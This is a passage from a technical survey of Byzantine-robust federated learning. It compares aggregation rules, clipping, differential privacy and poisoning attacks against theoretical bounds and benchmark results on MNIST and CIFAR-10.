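Mixing takes on the order of dn² operations, compared with about dn for the median, because the server has to compare every pair of updates, as it does for Krum. With 1,000 users, mixing takes roughly a thousand times as many operations as the median, although Allouah and colleagues note that approximate neighbour searches could reduce that number.

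### Clipping the longest updates

The server can also clip updates before aggregating them, by choosing a threshold C and shortening every longer vector to length C without changing its direction. Experimenters had often used a fixed threshold, but Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, prove that any rule loses its robustness guarantee when the threshold is fixed.

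This is because κ has to hold for updates of every size. Suppose the clipping threshold C is 2 and every user sends 10. The aggregation rule receives only 2s and returns something close to 2. The honest updates have zero variance but the error is nonzero, so no finite κ can bound it.

In that case the server only takes too short a step in the right direction. Clipping does more damage when users differ. Suppose ten honest users send −1 and an eleventh sends 10, so the mean is 0 and the model is at its best point. After clipping at 2, the mean is −0.73, and training moves away from the best model although nobody has attacked. In the paper's MNIST tests, a fixed threshold of 2 protected training when attackers reversed their gradients but not when they changed their labels.

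The paper's alternative, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), sets the threshold anew in each round.

1. The server sorts the updates by length.
2. It computes k, which is 2f(n − f)/n rounded down.
3. It shortens the k longest updates to the length of the next longest.

For seven users, two of them attackers, k is 2. If the honest users send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 and the attackers send −6 and −6, the server shortens both false updates to −1.1. The plain mean is then 0.4, far from 1.0, because clipping limits the length of a false update but not its direction, so the server still needs a robust rule after clipping. If the updates are 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 and 5, ARC changes nothing, because the third longest update is as long as the longest.

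Allouah and colleagues prove that a rule with coefficient κ has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa+\frac{2f}{n-2f}$$

after adaptive clipping. This is never more than 3κ, so the order of the error stays the same. The added term leaves room for errors like the one with eleven users, which ARC can also make. If the server prepares for one attacker, it shortens the honest 10 to 1, and the mean becomes −0.82.

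The paper's conclusion that adding ARC has no downside holds for the order of the guaranteed error but not for the constants. With 20 users, three of them Byzantine, and B² = 2, a rule with the best possible κ of 3/14 satisfies the general training theorem's condition that κB² < 1. After clipping, the bound on κ is 9/14, which is too large for the theorem to apply.

ARC also has an advantage that κ does not measure. Since k is at least f, the k + 1 longest updates include at least one honest one, so no clipped update is longer than the longest honest update. Allouah and colleagues conclude that the same bound holds for the aggregate under every robust rule. It does hold for the geometric median, which returns a weighted average of its inputs, and for Krum, which returns one of its inputs, but it can fail for the coordinate-wise median. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1,1,0), (1,0,1)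 and (0,1,1), which all have length 1.41, is (1,1,1), which has length 1.73.

Limiting the length of each step restricts how far attackers can move the model during training. If every honest gradient at the starting model has length at most ζ, the paper proves a finite error bound even where the general lower bound goes to infinity, and a breakdown point of one half instead of 1/(2 + B²). This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which relied on a best model that could be arbitrarily far away. In the earlier example with 20 users and B² = 2, five honest users had the gradient α(θ − z), ten had no relevant data and five were Byzantine. If training starts at 0, the five honest users' initial gradients have length αz, so αz is at most ζ. The tie between five honest and five Byzantine users remains, but it forces an error of at most ζ/6 in the gradient.

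The paper proves an improvement below the old breakdown point only in a very narrow range. For B² = 2, the Byzantine share has to be below 1/4 by no more than one part in 1,440, which is possible only with more than 1,440 users. Even then, the theorem's bound on the squared gradient is about 90G² or more. The paper's experiments had fewer than 20 users, so this theorem can't explain ARC's large gains in them. As the theory suggests, those gains depended on the starting point, and they vanished when the initial parameters were five times as large.

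ARC costs little, since the server only has to compute and sort n lengths.

### Several local steps and a sample of users

The proofs so far cover methods in which each user sends one gradient or running average per round. Federated averaging reduces communication by having users take several local steps before each upload. In RAGA, the method from *Federated Learning Resilient to Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity* (2024), each honest user takes several stochastic gradient steps and uploads the resulting vector. The server then moves the model by the geometric median of the uploads, scaled by the server's own learning rate.

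No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server approximates it with Weiszfeld's algorithm. The algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the updates, giving more weight to those nearer the current guess. Each pass takes on the order of nd operations for n updates with d coordinates each.

Local steps do not fix the weakness of the geometric median. Suppose fifty honest users have the loss (θ + 1)²/2, fifty have (θ − 1)²/2, and one attacker imitates the second group. The users' vectors still form two clusters after any number of local steps, and the geometric median always falls in the cluster of 51. The model therefore converges to 1 instead of 0, the minimizer of the average honest loss. The squared gradient of that loss stays at 1, which equals G² in this example. An error of order (f/n)G² would be about a hundred times smaller.

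Local steps can also introduce error. If one user's loss is θ²/2 and another's is 9(θ − 1)²/2, their average is lowest at 0.9. After many local steps, each user has reached its own best model, 0 or 1, and the average of those is 0.5. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) limits this drift by making each local step shorter in proportion to the number of local steps. For any rule with coefficient κ, and users who compute full gradients, it proves that the error is at most a floor of 90κG² plus a term that shrinks as T^(−2/3). The floor has the same order as with one step per round.

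When the server samples users each round, the Byzantine share of a sample equals the population's share on average, but a single sample can have a Byzantine majority. With 100 users, 10 of them Byzantine, and samples of 10, attackers make up at least half the sample about once in 1,500 rounds. One such round is enough for them to change the model arbitrarily. The probability of at least one in 1,000 rounds is about 49%. With samples of 20, it falls to about one in 100,000.

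Chen and colleagues report that in 2024 Allouah and co-authors proved a nearly optimal rate for sampled users, provided the server assumes a larger Byzantine share in each sample than exists among all users. How much larger depends on the sample size. A sample of 20 from the population above contains two attackers on average, but the probability that at least one sample in 1,000 rounds has more than seven is about 2%, so a cautious design would allow for seven or eight.

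### The cost of misjudging f

A server never knows the true number of Byzantine users, f, so it has to choose a number to prepare for, which Chen and colleagues call f̂. They study what happens when f̂ differs from f.

If f̂ is too low, the error can be unbounded. In the seven-user example where the honest users agree, if both attackers send 100, a trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 removes only one of the false values and returns 20.8. Larger false values would raise the result further. Chen and colleagues prove that training can diverge in this situation from any starting point.

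The median has the advantage of not depending on f̂, but it loses this advantage when the updates are mixed first. With f̂ = 1, the server replaces each update with the average of the six updates nearest to it, including itself. Since only five users are honest, every honest user's average includes a 100. The median of the mixed values is 17.5, compared with 1.0 without mixing.

Overestimating f is safer but also has a cost. The argument behind the lowest possible κ carries over. If n − f̂ users send 0 and f̂ users send 1, the rule has to return 0. If only f users are Byzantine and all of them sent 0, then a share p = f̂/(n − f) of the honest users sent 1. The honest mean is p and the honest variance is p(1 − p), so the ratio of squared error to variance is

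$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

No rule prepared for f̂ Byzantine users can have a smaller κ than this. With 100 users and one attacker, the lower limit on κ is 0.01 if the server prepares for one attacker and 0.25 if it prepares for 20. If the server samples 20 users and two of them are attackers, the limit is 0.125 when it prepares for two and 0.8 when it prepares for eight.

Chen and colleagues prove that the same factor times G² is a lower bound on the squared gradient in training, even if all the Byzantine users behave honestly. They call their upper and lower bounds tight because both have the same order, but for Krum after mixing, the upper bound is 7,560 times the lower one.

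They also measured this loss in accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 16 users, a trimmed mean and no Byzantine users. The table gives the accuracy when users have very different mixes of image classes and when their mixes are similar.

| Prepared for (f̂) | f̂/(16 − f̂) | Accuracy, very different users | Accuracy, similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 48.5% | 77.9% |
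| 7 | 0.78 | 43.4% | 77.9% |

When there were no attackers, preparing for seven lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points if users' data differed strongly and by about two if they were similar. When four users were Byzantine and sent random noise, preparing for three left accuracy for very different users at 11.5%, close to guessing among ten classes. Preparing for four raised it to 54.6%, while preparing for seven gave 43.7%. A server that is unsure of f should therefore overestimate it rather than underestimate it, but overestimating lowers accuracy more when users' data differ more.

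### Adding differential privacy

Updates can reveal information about the data used to compute them. User-level differential privacy limits this by requiring that a change to one honest user's entire dataset have little effect on what the server publishes. The probability of any set of outputs can change by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Robust aggregation makes it harder to hide each user's influence. The server does this by adding random noise, which must be large enough to cover the biggest change that one user could cause. If seven users send 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and one of them switches from 5 to 0, the mean drops by 0.71 but the median drops from 5 to 0.

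Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, prove that when users' data differ, the squared gradient that any such algorithm can guarantee is at least of order

$$\frac fn\,G^2+\Big(1+\frac fn\Big)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}.$$

The first part of the bound is the familiar error floor, and the second is the error added by privacy. The factor 1 + f/n comes from a construction in which the two problems interact, but it is always less than 1.5 because f/n is below one half. Up to a constant factor, the bound is therefore the sum of the errors that requiring robustness and privacy would add separately.

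The privacy term in the error bound can easily be larger than the robustness term. For a model with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 users, 10 of them Byzantine, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the robustness term is 0.01G² and the privacy term is 0.44G², ignoring constants. If the share of Byzantine users is fixed, the privacy term falls as 1/n², where n is the number of users, while the robustness term stays constant. The two terms are equal at about 6,700 users for this model, or about 75,000 for a model with a million parameters.

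The bound does not depend on the number of data points per user because, in the worst case, each user holds many copies of a single point that differs from user to user, and more copies do not reduce the error. The bound does not depend on B either, so it understates the error for populations close to their breakdown point.

Xiang and colleagues also propose ByzULDP, an algorithm that reduces the noise the server needs. Each honest user clips its gradients to a fixed length and sends a running average of them. Before aggregating, the server replaces each user's vector with a weighted average of that vector, with weight 1 − β, and the server's previous output, with weight β. It then applies a robust rule, adds noise and updates the model. Reusing the previous output reveals nothing new because that output is already public. Each user's influence is multiplied by 1 − β, so with β = 0.9, the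 switch that moved the median by 5 would move it by 0.5. However, the server also responds more slowly to new gradients.

For strongly convex losses, Xiang and colleagues report that the error left after long training is of the same order as their lower bound, and that the rest of the error falls as 1/T. For non-convex losses, the part of the error that training can remove falls as 1/√T. These guarantees assume that users trust the server, which sees each user's vector before adding any noise.

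## Simulated attacks on non-i.i.d. benchmarks

Researchers use simulations to estimate how much damage attackers do in populations more ordinary than the worst case covered by proofs. They divide a public dataset, usually of labelled images, unevenly among simulated users and turn some of the users into attackers. The results depend heavily on how they split the data and which attack they choose.

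### Ways of making users differ

Most experimenters vary the mix of labels that each user holds. In the most extreme split, each user has images of only one class. Karimireddy and colleagues come close to this on MNIST by sorting the training images by digit and cutting the sorted list into equal pieces, one for each honest user. With 20 honest users, about two hold each digit.

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, sort a share ρ of the data and distribute the rest among users at random. Raising ρ from 0 to 1 takes users' data from alike to as different as sorting allows.

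*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a Dirichlet split. In the usual version, the experimenter draws the users' shares of each class from a Dirichlet distribution, and a smaller concentration parameter β makes the shares more uneven. With 50 users, the standard deviation of a user's share of a class is 1.75 times the mean share at β = 0.3, 1.4 times at β = 0.5 and 1.2 times at β = 0.7.

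All these splits create population heterogeneity, since a user who draws only 3s would still have only 3s after drawing a million images. But an image has the same label no matter which user holds it, so a large enough network can fit every user's data at once. The splits leave out users like the two tennis fans, who want different endings to the same sentence.

Neither ρ nor β translates directly into G and B, so an experimenter cannot tell from them where theory predicts failure. Ruan and colleagues varied B² itself, and the final error rose with it, but their simulation had one parameter and no attackers.

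### The standard attacks

In sign flipping, also called bit flipping, attackers reverse the sign of their updates. If f of the n clients are attackers and send the exact negative of the honest mean, the plain mean shrinks to (n − 2f)/n of the honest mean's length but keeps its direction as long as attackers are a minority. Plain averaging therefore still works against this version under that condition.

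Inner-product manipulation multiplies the reversed mean by a chosen factor. Karimireddy and colleagues used a factor of 0.1, and Wang and colleagues object that ordinary averaging can handle so weak an attack. They chose 3(n − f)/f instead, which is enough to reverse the plain mean. (Their formula as printed has an extra minus sign, which would make the attack point the right way. This is presumably a slip.)

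A subtler attack uses false values that fall within the spread of the honest ones. In each coordinate, the attackers send the honest users' mean shifted by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation. Karimireddy and colleagues used a multiple of about 0.25 with 20 honest users and five attackers. If the honest values are roughly normal, about eight of them lie beyond the false value in the direction of the shift. Those eight and the attackers' five make up 13 of the 25 values, so the median is the attackers' value. When honest users differ more, their standard deviation is larger and the shift moves the model further.

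In the mimicry attack described earlier, every attacker copies one honest user. To choose that user, Karimireddy and colleagues find the direction in which honest updates vary most, then pick a user whose updates lie far along it.

### Sorted digits, with and without attackers

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, without momentum, and ran each test three times. In the runs without attackers, each digit was about half as common as the one before, in both the training and test images. In the runs with mimicry, all digits were about equally common and five of 25 users were attackers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Paired" means the server used bucketing with groups of two.

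| Rule | No attack, i.i.d. | No attack, sorted | No attack, sorted, paired | Mimicry, i.i.d. | Mimicry, sorted | Mimicry, sorted, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 95.6 | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 97.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

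The scores under mimicry are lower even for i.i.d. users partly because those runs lasted 600 rounds instead of 4,500.

Even without attackers, the split alone degraded three of the rules. The paper's appendix gives 24 users for this test, although the main text says 20. With 24, about twelve users hold only the most common digit, six hold only the second most common, three hold only the third, and the last three hold the seven rarest digits between them. A model that recognised only the two most common digits would score about 75%, and one that recognised only the top three would score about 88%. Both median rules scored between these figures.

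Mimicry harms Krum most. The copied update has five exact duplicates among its nearest neighbours, which gives it a very good score, so Krum tends to return the gradient of a user who holds only one digit. The plain mean is affected much less. If the attackers copy one of the two users who hold 7s, the share of updates that come from 7s rises from 10% to 28%, but every other digit still has 8%.

Bucketing in pairs improved all three rules on sorted data, though under mimicry it left Krum at 53% and the median at 79%. In every column, the plain mean was the best rule or within 0.1 points of the best. Mimicry is therefore a danger mainly to servers that have replaced the mean to defend against other attacks.

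Centred clipping's scores were closest to those of the plain mean. The server starts from a guess at the average, such as its previous output. It calculates each user's difference from that guess, shortens any difference longer than a set radius, and adds the average of the resulting differences to the guess. The radius was 10 in these runs. If honest users' differences were rarely that long, the rule would have acted almost exactly like the plain mean, which would explain its scores.

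Karimireddy and colleagues also ran five attacks on sorted digits, again with five attackers among 25 users. Pairing helped nearly every rule under nearly every attack. Momentum alone was not enough against small shifts and inner-product manipulation. In a test with 53 users, centred clipping with pairing still worked when nearly a quarter of them were attackers.

### One digit per user

Allouah and colleagues offer a more extreme test as evidence for their breakdown point. Ten honest users each held images of a different digit, drawn from a tenth of MNIST, and trained a logistic regression model for 500 rounds. Between one and nine attackers joined them and used a sign-flipping attack. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing and then the trimmed mean, Krum, the median or the geometric median.

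All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the users were Byzantine. The number of honest users was fixed, so adding a fourth attacker raised the Byzantine share from 3/13 (23%) to 4/14 (29%). If the failure marks the breakdown point 1/(2 + B²), then B² is between 1.5 and 2.3. A breakdown at exactly one quarter would mean B² = 2.

The experiment does not independently confirm that value. Allouah and colleagues estimated G and B for this task from gradients at 101 points on a line between the trained model and a very distant one. But for each f they considered only values of B² up to (n − 2f)/f, a limit obtained by rearranging the breakdown formula. They therefore assumed that every number of attackers they tested was tolerable, so their estimate cannot be used to predict how many would be too many.

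The failure may also come from the rules, whose κ may be well above the best possible value. The guarantee for training requires κB² < 1, so rules with a larger κ could fail at a smaller B². If four attackers sent the negative of the honest mean, the plain mean of the 14 updates would still point in the right direction, with 43% of the honest mean's length. The robust rules may have failed against an attack that plain averaging would have withstood.

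Sign flipping is probably not the worst attack on this population either. Only one honest user holds 7s, so a single attacker who sent updates computed from mislabelled 7s would supply as much evidence about that digit as the honest user does.

Results from Wang and colleagues support the general claim that tolerance depends on heterogeneity. They tested combinations of mixing followed by an ordinary aggregation rule on MNIST with 20 users, under their stronger version of the inner-product manipulation attack. The combinations stayed accurate with nine attackers when half the data was sorted (ρ = 0.5), but failed with only six once ρ was above 0.8.

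### Regression with one data point per user

In the least-squares tests by Allouah and colleagues, by contrast, honest users differ only because their samples are tiny. Each user holds one point drawn at random from the same small public dataset, so they all share a distribution, and more data per user would remove the differences.

With 20 honest users and one to 19 attackers, the server used mixing and a trimmed mean for 40,000 rounds against sign flipping, inner-product manipulation, small shifts and mimicry. The theory predicts that the excess loss will settle at or below

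$$\frac{3\kappa}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta_*)\rVert^2 .$$

The measured error follows a curve of similar shape, but the bound is uninformative once more than a quarter of the users are Byzantine.

Allouah and colleagues estimated κ from the errors the aggregation rule made during training. The two curves therefore agree in shape partly because the theoretical one uses the data it is supposed to predict. A server could not draw that curve beforehand, because it would not know which updates were honest.

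### Gradient splitting

Liu and colleagues trace the failures on non-i.i.d. data to two opposite mistakes. Some aggregation rules are designed to keep all honest updates, but on CIFAR-10 they also admitted many more Byzantine ones when users' data differed. Others, such as the median, exclude Byzantine updates but also discard honest ones, which moves the result away from the honest mean when the discarded updates are unusual.

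Their method, GAS, uses a robust rule only to decide whom to trust.

1. The server divides the d coordinates at random into p groups, which cuts every update into p short pieces.
2. It applies an existing rule, such as the median, to each group of pieces separately.
3. It measures how far each user's piece lies from the result for that group, and adds up the user's p distances.
4. It averages the complete updates of the n − f users with the lowest totals.

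Suppose there are 100 groups. An unusual honest user differs from the reference by 10 in one group and not at all in the others, while an attacker differs by 1 in every group. Both are at distance 10 over the whole vector. After splitting, the group distances still add up to 10 for the honest user, but they add up to 100 for the attacker. The method therefore exposes attackers who spread a small deviation over many coordinates. An attacker who put the whole deviation into one group would also have a total of 10, and splitting would not help tell them apart from the honest user.

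The main CIFAR-10 tests had 50 users, 10 of them Byzantine. The table gives accuracy under the small-shift attack without and with splitting. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates Krum ranks best, and DnC uses a random sample of coordinates to find and remove outliers.

| Rule | β = 0.3 (most different) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 (most similar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 → 52.8 | 37.0 → 55.7 | 31.0 → 55.6 |
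| Median | 25.6 → 41.0 | 28.8 → 46.6 | 34.0 → 53.3 |
| Geometric median | 20.1 → 48.8 | 15.4 → 52.7 | 18.1 → 53.3 |
| DnC | 60.0 → 60.2 | 61.1 → 61.9 | 62.2 → 62.5 |

Splitting raised accuracy in every case, but hardly at all for DnC, which did better without splitting than the other three rules did with it. Liu and colleagues write that splitting helps more when users differ more. Between β = 0.3 and β = 0.7, this holds for three of their six rules, including Multi-Krum, but not for the median, the geometric median or DnC. Without splitting, two of the rules in the table do not improve steadily as users become more similar, which suggests that the particular random division of data among users matters.

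Even with splitting, accuracy falls as the number of attackers grows. With 15 attackers among the 50 users and β = 0.5, splitting raised Multi-Krum's accuracy only from 10.0% to 34.7% and the median's from 18.9% to 31.0%, while DnC reached 57.3% without splitting.

Accuracy also depends on the number of groups, p, which the server chooses. In Liu and colleagues' convergence bound, a larger p always lowers the error, but in their test with Multi-Krum, accuracy rose from 55.1% with 100 groups to 63.9% with 10,000, then fell to 57.7% when every coordinate was its own group.

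### The truncated-quadratic loss

Wang and colleagues start from a weakness in centred clipping, which limits a distant attacker's influence but never eliminates it. This follows from their proof that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows with the square of an update's distance up to a threshold τ and linearly beyond it.

In the example where the honest users agree, their five values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and two attackers send 100. Suppose τ is fixed at 1. At any estimate v near the honest values, the honest users together pull the estimate by 5(1 − v), and each attacker pulls it by 1. These pulls balance at v = 1.4, so the estimate settles there even if the server starts from the honest mean of 1.0.

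The truncated-quadratic loss is flat beyond the threshold:

$$\phi(r)=\begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } r\le\tau\\ \tau^2/2 & \text{if } r>\tau.\end{cases}$$

To minimise it, the server starts from an estimate v and repeatedly applies

$$v\leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_{i:\,\lVert x_i-v\rVert\le\tau}(x_i-v).$$

Updates further away than τ have no effect. In the example, the estimate stays at 1.0.

The threshold τ matters more when users disagree, because too small a value discards honest minorities. In the convergence proof, the server sets τ from the honest mean and variance, which it cannot know. In practice, it estimates them with the coordinate-wise median and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that median. If the updates are 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 and 5, the median is 5 and the median absolute deviation is zero. A server that starts at the median therefore sets τ to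 zero and returns 5, as the ordinary median would. On MNIST, however, Wang and colleagues found that estimated thresholds worked about as well as the true ones.

In their MNIST tests, 20 users, six of them Byzantine, trained a small convolutional network with momentum. These are some of the accuracies:

| Rule | Sign flipping, ρ = 0.5 | Sign flipping, ρ = 0.7 | Mimicry, ρ = 0.5 | Mimicry, ρ = 0.7 |
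|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 82.7 | 10.3 | 94.0 | 91.9 |
| Median | 91.1 | 36.0 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Geometric median | 9.6 | 9.4 | 94.2 | 91.1 |
| Krum | 50.3 | 10.2 | 91.3 | 60.1 |
| Huber | 9.8 | 9.8 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| Truncated-quadratic | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.0 | 92.6 |

At ρ = 0.7, the new rule's lowest accuracy over six attacks was 92.1%, while every other rule fell to about 10% under at least one of them. However, Huber did better than the new rule under mimicry and small shifts, by one to three percentage points. The attackers in those cases stay close enough to the honest users to fall within the threshold, where the new rule counts their updates in full.

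The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar but less pronounced. With four attackers among 25 users and ρ = 0.4, the new rule's lowest accuracy across the six attacks was 68.2%, compared with 53.3% for the geometric median, the next best. The paper's worst-case column does not always match these lowest scores. When Wang and colleagues reduced ρ to 0.3 and 0.2, the new rule was still ahead under sign flipping and inner-product manipulation, while several rules were about equal under mimicry.

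The proofs do not explain this advantage. Wang and colleagues give the Huber and truncated-quadratic rules the same bound on κ, which is 14.4 when 30% of users are Byzantine. The trimmed mean has a lower bound at that share, 7.9, yet performed much worse in the tests. A separate theorem shows that when attackers send outliers, Huber's error grows with heterogeneity and the Byzantine share. Truncation removes that error, but it cannot lower the error floor of order (f/n)G², which attackers can cause without sending outliers.

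### Few users, small models and fixed attacks

Most of these tests had between 10 and 53 users. One attacker among 20 users is 5% of the population, so the results do not show what one malicious user in a thousand could do. The tests also have few honest users per class and no small group whose data differ from everyone else's. The models range from logistic regression to ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters. All of them are far smaller than the language models that El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt can be made secure.

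Under the standard threat model, attackers know the aggregation rule, but the attacks in these tests mostly come from earlier papers and are not adapted to the new defence. An attacker could target GAS by concentrating the deviation in a few coordinates. Against a truncated-quadratic rule, an attacker would do best to send a false value just inside the threshold. With τ = 1 in the seven-user example, two attackers who send 1.9 instead of 100 move the estimate from 1.0 to 1.26. High accuracy against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand attackers who know how it works.

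Tuning makes the scores harder to interpret. Karimireddy and colleagues scaled the clipping radius with momentum and found that this usually worked but failed at β = 0.99 when attackers changed labels. A server without trusted test data could not directly detect such a failure. Liu and colleagues report the highest accuracy at any point in training, but such a server also could not identify the best model of a run.

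Some averages also combine successful runs with failed ones. Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 66% for Krum, with a standard deviation of 49 points, under sign flipping with seven attackers and ρ = 0.5. Two good runs and one complete failure would produce about these figures.

### Where the rankings disagree

Centred clipping has the most contradictory record. Karimireddy and colleagues strongly recommend it after their MNIST tests, but its supposed equivalent, Huber, scored 9.8% under sign flipping in the MNIST tests of Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used a larger share of attackers and much stronger momentum. They also divided the data among all 20 users, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues divided it among honest users only. The six attackers in the Wang tests could therefore hold most of the images of three digits. If each attacker reverses the gradient of its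 own data, training can increase the loss on those digits, because honest users hold too small a share of the images to counteract this. Huber did not fail every sign-flipping test in the Wang paper, scoring 60% on CIFAR-10 with four attackers among 25 users.

Karimireddy and colleagues found that the geometric median was the best of the three older rules under mimicry. Liu and colleagues found it worse than the ordinary median under small shifts on CIFAR-10, at all three levels of heterogeneity. DnC's rank depends on the dataset. It was the strongest unassisted rule under small shifts on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy fell to 5.6% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet when attackers changed labels.

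Bucketing helped every older rule on sorted digits, but Wang and colleagues report that it made rules fail once more than four of 20 users were attackers. Theory explains the difference, because with five attackers and groups of two, a random shuffle puts each attacker in a different pair 52% of the time, which gives them control of half of the ten averages. Liu and colleagues tested a smaller Byzantine share of one fifth and found that GAS did better than bucketing in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10. Bucketing lowered DnC's accuracy under five of six attacks.

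The advice to overestimate the number of attackers also depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues found that preparing for one attacker too few was disastrous when attackers sent random noise. When 20% of users were Byzantine and sent slightly shifted updates, Liu and colleagues got better results from removing 10% of users than 30% for five of their six rules. Letting in a few small shifts did less harm than discarding unusual honest users. Wang and colleagues found that the truncated-quadratic rule lost little accuracy even when the server prepared for almost half the users to be Byzantine.

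The two newer methods have not been ranked on a common test. Wang and colleagues did not compare their rule with GAS or DnC, and the CIFAR-10 scores in the two papers come from different networks, data splits and numbers of users.

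## Attackers who can only poison data

In the lower-bound proofs for users whose data differ, attackers send only what an honest user might have sent. Attackers who can only poison data could send the same messages by choosing suitable data and following the protocol, so the error floor should remain. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) prove this in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*.

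Attackers who choose whole datasets can carry out the construction by Karimireddy and colleagues, so the excess loss is again at least of order (f/n)G²/μ. The trimmed mean with momentum reaches this order even against Byzantine users, so preparing for them does not worsen the order of the server's error if the attackers can only poison data. But the constants in the two bounds differ widely. With 100 users, 10 of them corrupt, the trimmed mean is guaranteed to bring the excess loss down only to 3.8G²/μ, over a hundred times the lower bound.

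Farhadkhani and colleagues also let attackers corrupt b of the m data points of every otherwise honest user. The best possible error is then of order

$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}+\frac bm\cdot\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\mu},$$

where σ_g² is the variance of the gradients within one user's data. An attacker who can poison a tenth of all data therefore does more harm by taking over a tenth of the users than by corrupting a tenth of each user's points, provided that users differ more from each other than their own data points do.

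Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about robust rules in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They argue that if attackers can change only labels and honest users differ enough, the server should use the plain mean, which a single Byzantine user can control completely.

### How far a false label can move a gradient

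Softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, has one parameter vector per class. For an image a with label b, the gradient for class k's parameters is (pₖ − 1)a if k = b and pₖa otherwise, where pₖ is the model's probability for class k. Changing the label from 6 to 3 adds a to the gradient for class 6 and subtracts a from the gradient for class 3, which moves the whole gradient by √2 times the length of a. Even a user who falsifies every label can therefore move its average gradient by at most √2 times the average length of its images.

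Peng and colleagues express this limit as a number A, the largest distance between a poisoned user's gradient and the honest mean. The plain mean's error follows directly. If x̄_B is the average of the f poisoned gradients and x̄_H the honest mean, then the mean x̄ of all n gradients satisfies

$$\bar x-\bar x_H=\frac fn\,(\bar x_B-\bar x_H),$$

so its error is at most (f/n)A. Putting this into the descent inequality for robust gradient descent gives, for full gradients and the learning rate 1/M,

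$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta_t)\rVert^2\le\Big(\frac fn\Big)^2A^2+\frac{2M(L_H(\theta_0)-L_H^*)}{T}.$$

Peng and colleagues prove an error floor of the same order for training with random batches and momentum. The bound holds even if most users are poisoned, but it may then be too large to be useful.

Their lower bound uses ξ, the largest distance between any honest user's gradient and the honest mean. Whatever the algorithm, as long as it does not know which users are honest, the average squared gradient can be as large as

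$$\frac18\Big(\frac fn\Big)^2\min(A,\xi)^2 .$$

The proof again compares two situations that have identical messages, but the situations now differ only in whose labels are false. The factor is (f/n)² rather than f/n because ξ, like the radius Δ earlier, is a bound that holds for every honest user.

The mean therefore has the best possible order of error when A is at most a constant times ξ. Peng and colleagues prove that this condition holds for softmax regression if each honest user holds a class that no other honest user has, and if all users' images have similar average lengths and no negative entries. For ten classes and nine honest users, their formulas allow A to be about eight times ξ. In their experiments, A and ξ were close for both softmax regression and neural networks.

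When users share a distribution and have plenty of data, ξ is close to zero but A is not. A robust rule then has almost no error, while the mean's error is still at least (f/n)²A².

### What robust rules discard

Suppose ten users each hold images of a different digit, and the model starts with all parameters at zero, so every class has probability 0.1. Take a pixel that is 1 in images of a 3 and 0 in all others. For this pixel's weight in class 3, the user with the 3s sends a gradient of −0.9 and the other nine send 0. The plain mean is −0.09, so the update raises the weight and the pixel starts to count as evidence for a 3. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean with one value cut from each end. Both rules discard the only gradient that carries information about the pixel, and they do the same for every pixel that is nonzero in images of only one digit.

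If the user with the 6s now labels them all as 3s, the honest mean for our pixel is −0.1 and the plain mean is still −0.09. The two robust rules still return 0, so their error is ten times the plain mean's. The attack succeeds on pixels peculiar to 6s, which now count as evidence for a 3 under the plain mean, but the attacker can't use false labels to erase what the other users contribute about their own digits.

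For the general case, Peng and colleagues measure a robust rule by ρ, the largest possible ratio of its error to the distance of the furthest honest update from the honest mean. The floor in training is of order ρ²ξ². With one poisoned user among ten, no rule can have ρ below 1/8, so the best guarantee for a robust rule is 0.016ξ², compared with 0.01A² for the mean. The same constants multiply both figures. Their bound for the trimmed mean, 1.27ξ², is much weaker. It includes a factor, omitted from their table of results, equal to the number of honest users or the number of parameters, whichever is smaller.

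The paper's title claims more than this comparison proves. The upper bounds for robust rules may be loose, and when the share of poisoned users is small, the best of these bounds have the same order as the bound for the mean. Experiments are needed to determine whether the mean is actually better.

### When the mean wins in tests

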